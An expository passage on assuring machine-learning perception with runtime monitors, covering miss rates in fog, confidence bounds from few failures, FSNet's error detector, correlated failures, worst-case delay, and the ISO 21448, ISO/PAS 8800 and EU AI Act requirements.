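A safety argument is a reasoned, evidence-based case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Guerin and colleagues propose that claiming more than the lowest level of assurance for emergency landing should require monitoring any machine learning component while it runs and testing it in the conditions of the actual operation. A safety argument that relies on a monitor needs evidence of how often the monitor misses failures, whether it fails together with the network it monitors, and how long it takes.

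A monitor's miss rate can vary with conditions, so a single figure is not enough. The drone monitor missed 18 per cent of unsafe zones in clear photographs and 34 per cent in fog. The estimate must also be based on enough failures. If a monitor catches every one of n independent failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 per cent confidence. For the ten volunteers' scans in Uppsala, that is 26 per cent. To support a claim of less than 1 per cent, the monitor would have to catch about 300 independent failures without a miss, and neighbouring frames of one video don't count as independent.

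In *FSNet*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) trained a network on Cityscapes to detect the pixels another network had misclassified. At a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, they report a false-positive rate of 21 per cent on Cityscapes and 44 per cent on an unfamiliar driving dataset, BDD100k. The paper doesn't specify whether a "positive" is a wrong pixel or a correct one. If it is a wrong pixel, the detector catches 95 per cent of the errors on BDD100k but falsely flags 44 per cent of the correct pixels, which would be a nuisance. If it is a correct pixel, the detector misses 44 per cent of the errors, which would defeat the safety argument.

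In either case, the evaluation sets the 95 per cent cutoff separately for each dataset, using that dataset's labels. A vehicle has to use the same cutoff everywhere, with no labels to adjust it. Conformal methods can provide a guarantee for that cutoff, but only in conditions like those in the calibration images.

The useful miss rate for a monitor is the one for cases where the network has already failed. Suppose that a network proposes an unsafe landing zone once in 100 attempts and that a monitor misses 10 per cent of unsafe zones in general. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 ends in an unsafe landing. If the monitor misses 60 per cent of the unsafe zones that the network wrongly proposes as safe, six in 1,000 do. Guerin and colleagues measured this second kind of miss rate, because the unsafe zones in their test were ones that the network had proposed as safe.

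The designs that detect errors best are often not independent of the network they monitor. The FSNet detector and the driving observer both take that network's internal features as input, and the drone monitor is the same network run again. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of their detector's advantage to the shared features. But if those features make a trailer look like sky, the detector starts from the same mistake. A separate perception path without AI avoids this if it doesn't depend on the same blinded camera.

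Guerin and colleagues report average times, which don't set an upper limit on the delay. Their system checks zones one at a time until it accepts one or runs out, so the longest delay is the time per zone multiplied by the largest number of zones. The safety argument also has to include the time the fallback takes. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres for each second between the error and the alarm, and then still has to brake.

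### Standards and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but cannot handle glare. Under the standard, manufacturers set and justify their own acceptance criteria. Besnier and colleagues cite its 2019 forerunner in arguing for detecting uncertain predictions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and covers both assurance arguments and measures during operation. Neither document sets a miss rate that an uncertainty monitor must achieve, so manufacturers have to justify the rate they choose.

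Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. An uncertainty map could help them interpret the output. Awareness of the bias is a modest safeguard, since teaching people about it did not reduce their omission errors in Skitka's experiment.

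The EU AI Act doesn't require a per-pixel uncertainty map, and for cars and drones it leaves most such requirements to separate vehicle and aviation laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

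It is unclear whether any product in routine use shows per-pixel uncertainty to its operators. The oncologists in Lund saw uncertainty maps in their hospital's ordinary planning software, but researchers had made and imported those maps for an experiment. The Uppsala display is a proposal, and the drone and driving monitors pass their results to software. However, a manufacturer could sell a product with such a display without publishing a study of it.
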